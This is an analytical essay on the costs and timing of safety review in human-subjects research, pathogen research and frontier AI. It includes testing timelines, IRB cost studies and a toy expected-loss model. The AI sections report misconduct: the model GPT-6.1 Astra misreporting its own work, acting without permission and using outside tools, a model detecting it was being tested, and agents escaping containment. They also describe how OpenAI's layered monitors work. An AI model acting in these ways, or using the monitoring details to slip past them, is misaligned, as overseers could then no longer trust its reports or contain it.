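| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | 1 week |
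| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. No tester in the table had that long. METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5, and UK AISI had 15 percent of the recommended time for Claude Opus 4.6. Many companies don't disclose how long testers had, so these figures may not be typical.

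A tester can run a ready-made test in a few days. It takes longer to design one for a new model's abilities, find out why a result looks odd, fix the test and run it again. When METR published its results on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it pointed out that it had done the work in "only three weeks". It had seven days with GPT-4.5. Testers may also have to work with an unfinished version. The GPT-4.5 checkpoint METR tested was earlier than the one OpenAI released.

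Apollo Research had the most serious difficulty. It received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later. The model often said it thought it was in a test, and Apollo expected the experiments needed to get around this to take significant time. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint.

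An IRB must finish reviewing a protocol before the trial can start, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a finished assessment from Apollo. More time would help outside testers, but a company can still release a model before they finish unless release requires their approval.

The US government has asked for more time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order creates no licensing or clearance requirement. Thirty days is about 21 business days, so a developer that offered the full period would just meet the European recommendation. The draft order had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs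 AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### Why OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

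This is the best evidence so far that late review can lead a company to withhold an AI model. OpenAI made the decision because of alignment test results, after paying to develop the model and within weeks of the planned launch. It gave up something it could have sold, since the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to withhold the model. Customers already had a good alternative, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company also expected its next models to be more capable and could work on making those safer. Fouchier, by contrast, had no second version of his discovery to publish if the first was too dangerous.

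The evidence was also unusually easy to interpret because OpenAI's staff could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with a model they had just released, and the new one did worse on the same kinds of behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, had struggled to decide whether its models had crossed an absolute threshold for danger. As insiders, OpenAI's staff also didn't have to finish within a week of receiving another company's checkpoint.

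Public attention probably helped. OpenAI had disclosed its second containment failure three days earlier, and the Alabama attorney general had already subpoenaed the company over the first. A new model that deceived its users or exceeded its permissions would have been especially embarrassing that month.

The kind of fault may also have mattered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, but said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI released it in September with extra protections against misuse. A company can put filters and monitors around a model with a dangerous skill, but it is harder to build a product around a model that gives false accounts of its own work. The most direct remedy for that fault is more training, which might have taken OpenAI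 past October anyway.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is weak evidence about whether outsiders could have stopped the release. It also can't show what the company would do if its most recent model were a year old and a competitor had just launched a better one.

Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from users, but OpenAI had to train and run the model to discover its faults, and during that time the public depended on the company's containment.

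## What review costs at each stage

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a product it had already paid to develop. IRBs seldom cause so large a loss, because they usually read a protocol before much work has gone into it. But they delay thousands of harmless studies by weeks or months. Moving review earlier tends to replace large losses on a few projects with small losses on many.

### Time and money spent on IRBs

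*The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers* (Sugarman and colleagues, 2005) found that the median centre spent about $742,000 a year on running its boards. Spending ranged from about $171,000 to $4.7 million. These figures are more than twenty years old and leave out the hours researchers spend on their applications.

Green and colleagues recorded how long it took to get a low-risk observational study approved at 43 Veterans Affairs sites. The boards disagreed about how to classify the study, and their approval times ranged from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. Over 19 months, the research team spent about 4,680 hours on approvals alone, or roughly 109 hours per site. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

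This was close to a worst case, since every site ran its own review. The number of days also includes time the board spent waiting for researchers to revise documents. But approval times leave out studies that were never approved, such as Scott Alexander's questionnaire project, which he abandoned after being told to make 27 changes, and studies that researchers never proposed because the paperwork looked too daunting.

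### One board for many sites

If 43 boards review the same protocol, they mostly duplicate each other's work. Since January 2018, NIH has therefore required most of the multi-site studies it funds in the United States to use a single board. The Common Rule extended a similar requirement to other federally funded research in January 2020.

The best early evidence comes from the National Cancer Institute's central board for large cancer trials, which hospitals could choose to use. Wagner and colleagues (2010) compared hospitals that used the board with hospitals that didn't. Reviews at participating hospitals finished about 34 days sooner, and each initial review saved about $717 worth of staff time. Even after these savings, the board had a net cost of about $55,000 a month, though more hospitals would have spread that cost further. Hospitals that volunteered may also have been better organised,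 so the board may not account for all of the 34 days.

Compulsory use of single IRB review has gone less smoothly. *Implementation of Single IRB Review for Multisite Human Subjects Research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) lists persistent problems, including duplicated reviews and new duties for research teams. A hospital that no longer decides whether a study is ethical still has to check local law, staff training and conflicts of interest, and many hospitals ask for much of the old paperwork to do it. The rule seems to have removed much of the repeated ethical judgement but less of the administration around it.

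Relying on a single board also makes mistakes more serious, because an oversight affects every site. Having several boards read the same protocol is wasteful, but one of them may notice a danger that the others missed. Sponsors have meanwhile moved towards commercial boards, which reviewed 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012, according to GAO. In an earlier GAO test, one of three commercial boards approved a fake trial of a dangerous gel.

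### Deaths from delayed treatments

The largest harm that critics attribute to IRBs is the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment. *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (Whitney and Schneider, 2011) proposes estimating these deaths by multiplying the number of lives a treatment saves each year by how long review delayed its use.

ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments published in 1988, shows how quickly deaths from delay can add up. Within five weeks, 13.2 percent of patients who received neither aspirin nor a clot-dissolving drug had died of heart attacks or other vascular causes, compared with 8.0 percent of those who received both. If the result led doctors to give both drugs to an extra 100,000 patients a year, it would save 5,200 lives a year, so each month of delay would lead to about 430 more deaths.

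The arithmetic is right, but it assumes, among other things, that the board's approval was what held the trial up. Dilts and colleagues (2009) counted at least 296 steps in opening a large cancer trial through the National Cancer Institute, and the median trial took 602 days to open. Researchers can negotiate contracts and order drugs while a board deliberates, so a board that takes 100 days may delay the trial by far less than that.

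The method also assumes that nobody else would have supplied the evidence. An Italian trial had already reported in 1986 that a clot-dissolving drug saved lives after a heart attack, so part of the benefit did not depend on ISIS-2. ISIS-2 was also unusually successful. Most experimental drugs fail, and delaying the trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Critics can fairly answer that delaying the trial of encainide and flecainide by a year would have meant another year in which doctors prescribed drugs that were killing their patients.

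Alexander's review of Whitney's book puts American deaths from delayed research at 10,000 to 100,000 a year. A rough way to test this is to suppose that boards delay all medical progress by six months. Patients then always receive the medicine of six months ago, and the number of extra deaths each year is half the number of lives that one year's progress saves. Between 1980 and 2019, the American death rate, adjusted for age, fell by about 1 percent a year. About 2.85 million Americans died in 2019, and 1 percent of that is about 28,000, so a six-month delay to everything behind that decline would cause about 14,000 deaths a year.

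For the low end of Alexander's range to be right, therefore, about 70 percent of the whole decline would have to come from research that boards had held up for six months. That seems too high, because people also smoked less and drove safer cars. The high end would require a delay of more than three and a half years even if medical research caused the entire decline. Whitney could reply that the decline would have been faster if boards had not discouraged so many studies, and death rates cannot show whether that is true. A toll in the thousands is still quite possible, and it would be far larger than the handful of research deaths that Whitney found. Whether it outweighs the deaths that boards prevented is unknown, because nobody has counted those.

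### What the funding pauses stopped

In the life sciences the visible costs come mostly from governments halting a whole category of work while they decide how to review it.

The pause that began in October 2014 covered experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible. It stopped 21 NIH projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. Some of the MERS projects aimed to adapt the virus to mice, because ordinary mice don't catch it and scientists needed an animal to test vaccines and drugs on. The pause covered this work because an adapted virus is more dangerous to mice. The remaining projects waited a little over three years, until December 2017.

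NIH granted an exception when it thought the work important enough to continue, which isn't the same as finding it safe. The ten exceptions therefore don't show that ten of the 21 projects were harmless, but they do show how imprecise a category is when nobody has yet examined the projects in it.

The next halt began with an executive order on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared to follow that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 7, NIH announced it would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and intended to suspend funding for existing work. It told researchers to look through their own projects and plan how to stop safely.

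*Science* reported that summer that NIH had suspended roughly 40 projects. NIH supports nearly 50,000 grants, so this was less than one project in a thousand, but about half of the suspended projects were on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises and which drugs might overcome it. The order counted making a microbe resistant to useful drugs as one of its dangerous outcomes, so this routine method could look prohibited.

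Any of those projects that NIH still has not released has lost more than a year. Nobody has published a figure for the money or results lost. Part of the loss would be hard to estimate anyway, because a laboratory that loses its trained staff can't just resume where it left off.

Late review has been less of a burden on biology as a whole, because journals hold up so few papers, but it can still delay an individual paper. The two bird flu papers took at least seven months to appear, although ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time. The dispute also led flu researchers to halt experiments for a year.

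### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy was supposed to replace blunt pauses with case-by-case review. Its critics include Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research. He said the ways agencies might carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage any work on infectious diseases.

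Lipsitch's complaint is the more useful one, because vague wording can both stop harmless experiments and let dangerous ones through. A virologist who can't tell whether the policy covers an experiment may also choose a different experiment, and the one dropped won't appear on any list of suspended projects.

The American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research that might help detect or treat disease. Better laboratories would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from copying a published method.

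Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that specialists in hospital infection control were also worried. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, said that completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies would undermine the main defence against outbreaks. His description overstates the policy, since the government can still fund the middle category after review. But if the review takes long enough, a researcher may see little difference from a ban. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap a new committee would fill. One gap is the lack of a referral standard, which GAO criticised in 2023.

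### What OpenAI's pauses cost

For frontier AI, nearly all the public information about the burden of review comes from one company over a few months. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any task that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could restart. This was in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on the company's largest planned run.

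OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. The only figure comes from outside experts, who told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That expense was part of the cost of the accident, and a review that prevented the break-in would have saved it.

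A pause could cost much more than the investigation. If a run needs 100,000 specialised chips that would each rent for $3 an hour, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $101 million. OpenAI kept using its chips for smaller runs, other research and work on existing products, so its loss was the difference in value between what the chips did and what they would otherwise have done. Even OpenAI may not know that figure precisely.

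Safety and alignment research also had to wait for the new secure environments. OpenAI limited the delay by moving that work into them first.

The second pause was shorter. It began after an agent reached the internet in September, and training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reports such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) came more than three weeks later. The two pauses total 25 days, but they covered different work, so the total doesn't measure how far OpenAI's research fell behind.

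The length of the delay to Astra's release is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced the original date. It was probably no more than 27 days, counting from when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision to hold the model back to when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch. The company then lost the whole October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, according to Gangwar. OpenAI could reuse much of the research in later models, but it couldn't sell GPT-6.1 Astra.

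A month's delay hurts a company more if its rivals keep working, because it may lose customers as well as progress. If every developer stopped for the same two weeks, each would lose two weeks of progress but none would lose its lead. Axios pointed out in August that OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's refusal to slow down might put the two on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

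### The price of monitoring

Monitoring requires ongoing compute. OpenAI estimated in August that this amounts to roughly 20 percent of the compute the monitored model uses to produce its output (its inference compute). The share varies a lot from task to task.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats this as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is too high. During reinforcement learning a model generates attempts at a task, and a separate computation then adjusts its weights. Only the first part is inference. If monitored inference takes up 40 percent of a cluster's work, monitoring adds about 8 percent to the total.

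The figure would be much higher if a monitor that uses a lot of computing read everything. OpenAI instead runs a lightweight detector on each token as the model produces it, looking for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. More powerful AI investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available only when the detector finds something. To use invented numbers, suppose the detector uses 5 percent as much computing as the model it watches. If it passes 1 percent of the work to an investigator that needs 15 times as much computing as that work did, the total comes to 20 percent. Passing on half as much would reduce the total to 12.5 percent, but the monitors would then probably miss more.

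False alarms also take time. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The company hasn't published how often this interrupts harmless work.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek. Customers may still wait longer for releases, since OpenAI acknowledged in November that its stricter requirements were slowing them.

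### An illustrative calculation

The costs above favor reviewing at different stages, and a small model shows how they combine. Its numbers are invented and have no unit, but it may help to think of 1 as $100,000, so that an ordinary project, worth 10, is worth $1 million.

Suppose that one project in 100 is hazardous (p = 0.01). A hazardous project does harm of H = 1,000 if nobody stops it, and a harmless project is worth V = 10. The two reviews differ as follows:

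| | Early review | Late review |
|---|---|---|
| k, the cost of holding the review | 0.1 | 1 |
| s, the chance of catching a hazardous project | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| f, the chance of stopping a harmless project | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| W, the work lost when reviewers stop a project | 0 | 5 |
| h, the share of the harm already done by the time of review | 0 | Varies |

The expected loss per project with one review is

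k + p[s(hH + W) + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)f(V + W).

The first term is the cost of the review itself. The second covers hazardous projects. If reviewers catch one, society loses the work and suffers whatever harm has already happened. If they miss it, society suffers all the harm. The last term is the cost of stopping harmless projects by mistake.

The loss from early review is 0.1 + 5 + 0.99 = 6.09, mostly from the half of hazardous projects that reviewers miss. The loss from late review is 2.19 + 9h. Holding a late review adds ten times as much to the loss as holding an early one, but it catches more hazardous projects and stops far fewer harmless ones. With no review, the loss is pH = 10.

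A project can also go through both reviews. Early reviewers remove half the hazardous projects and a tenth of the harmless ones, so about 90 percent of all projects go on to the more expensive late review. If errors in the two reviews are independent, the expected loss is 2.64 + 4.5h.

| Share of harm done before late review (h) | No review | Early only | Late only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.09 | **2.19** | 2.64 |
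| 0.25 | 10 | 6.09 | 4.44 | **3.77** |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.09 | 6.69 | **4.89** |
| 0.9 | 10 | **6.09** | 10.29 | 6.69 |

Late review alone is best when h is below about 0.10, both reviews together are best between 0.10 and 0.77, and early review alone is best above 0.77. When h is 0.9, late review is slightly worse than no review, because it can still prevent only a little harm, which doesn't justify its cost.

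The middle range depends on assuming that early and late reviewers make mistakes independently, which is probably too generous. An experiment like the mousepox study, whose danger isn't visible in the plan, may also be harder than average to judge once it is finished. Suppose late reviewers still catch 90 percent of hazardous projects overall, but only 80 percent of those the early reviewers missed. Holding both reviews then gives 3.14 + 4h and is best only when h is between about 0.19 and 0.74.

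The share of hazardous projects matters even more. If it is one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the loss without review falls to 1. The loss would be about 1.6 with early review alone and at least 1.25 with late review, so neither is worth holding. Early review reduces the loss only if at least one project in about 455 is hazardous. This is the critics' argument about surveys, expressed in numbers. But if the rarer hazard is also ten times as harmful, the results are almost identical to the original ones, because they depend mostly on p multiplied by H. Rarity alone therefore doesn't justify skipping review of a pathogen experiment.

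The model leaves out the option of asking for changes. Reviewers usually do this and seldom stop a project outright, so a mistaken objection often loses less than V. The model also treats late review as a single event. Repeated checks would lower h by catching harm sooner, but each would add another k and another chance of a false alarm.

### Which of these numbers anyone knows

In human-subjects research, k is the best-measured input, through studies like those of Sugarman and Green. Nobody knows p or s, because no national record shows which rejected protocols would have hurt people. The false-stop rate f is also unknown, although boards disagree so often that it can't be very small. If review waits until the trial is over, h is almost 1 for the injury from a single dose. The other numbers then hardly affect the choice between early and late review, though they still affect whether a low-risk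 study needs any review.

For pathogen research, the largest unknowns are p and H. An escaped virus might infect one laboratory worker or cause a pandemic, so estimates of H can differ by a factor of many thousands. The 2014 and 2025 suspensions give a count of stopped projects, but estimating f requires knowing how many of those were harmless. It is just as hard to estimate s, because dangerous projects can go unflagged. The value of h depends on the kind of harm. If a third of the expected harm from an experiment would come from an escape before publication and the rest from later misuse, h is about 0.33, within the range where the example favours both reviews. Virologists and their critics disagree about that split.

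AI developers know more about their own costs than they publish. OpenAI has disclosed a percentage for monitoring but not the dollar cost, and only the company can estimate what a month's delay to a model would cost. There are too few frontier models to estimate p from frequencies, and testers can't be confident about s when a model may detect that it is being tested. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out whether stopping it was a mistake.

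The incidents so far make h hardest to estimate for AI. The damage at Hugging Face was small compared with what people fear from a dangerous model available to the public, which suggests a low h. But if a more capable model escaped during a test and nobody could shut it down, nearly all the harm would come before any release review.
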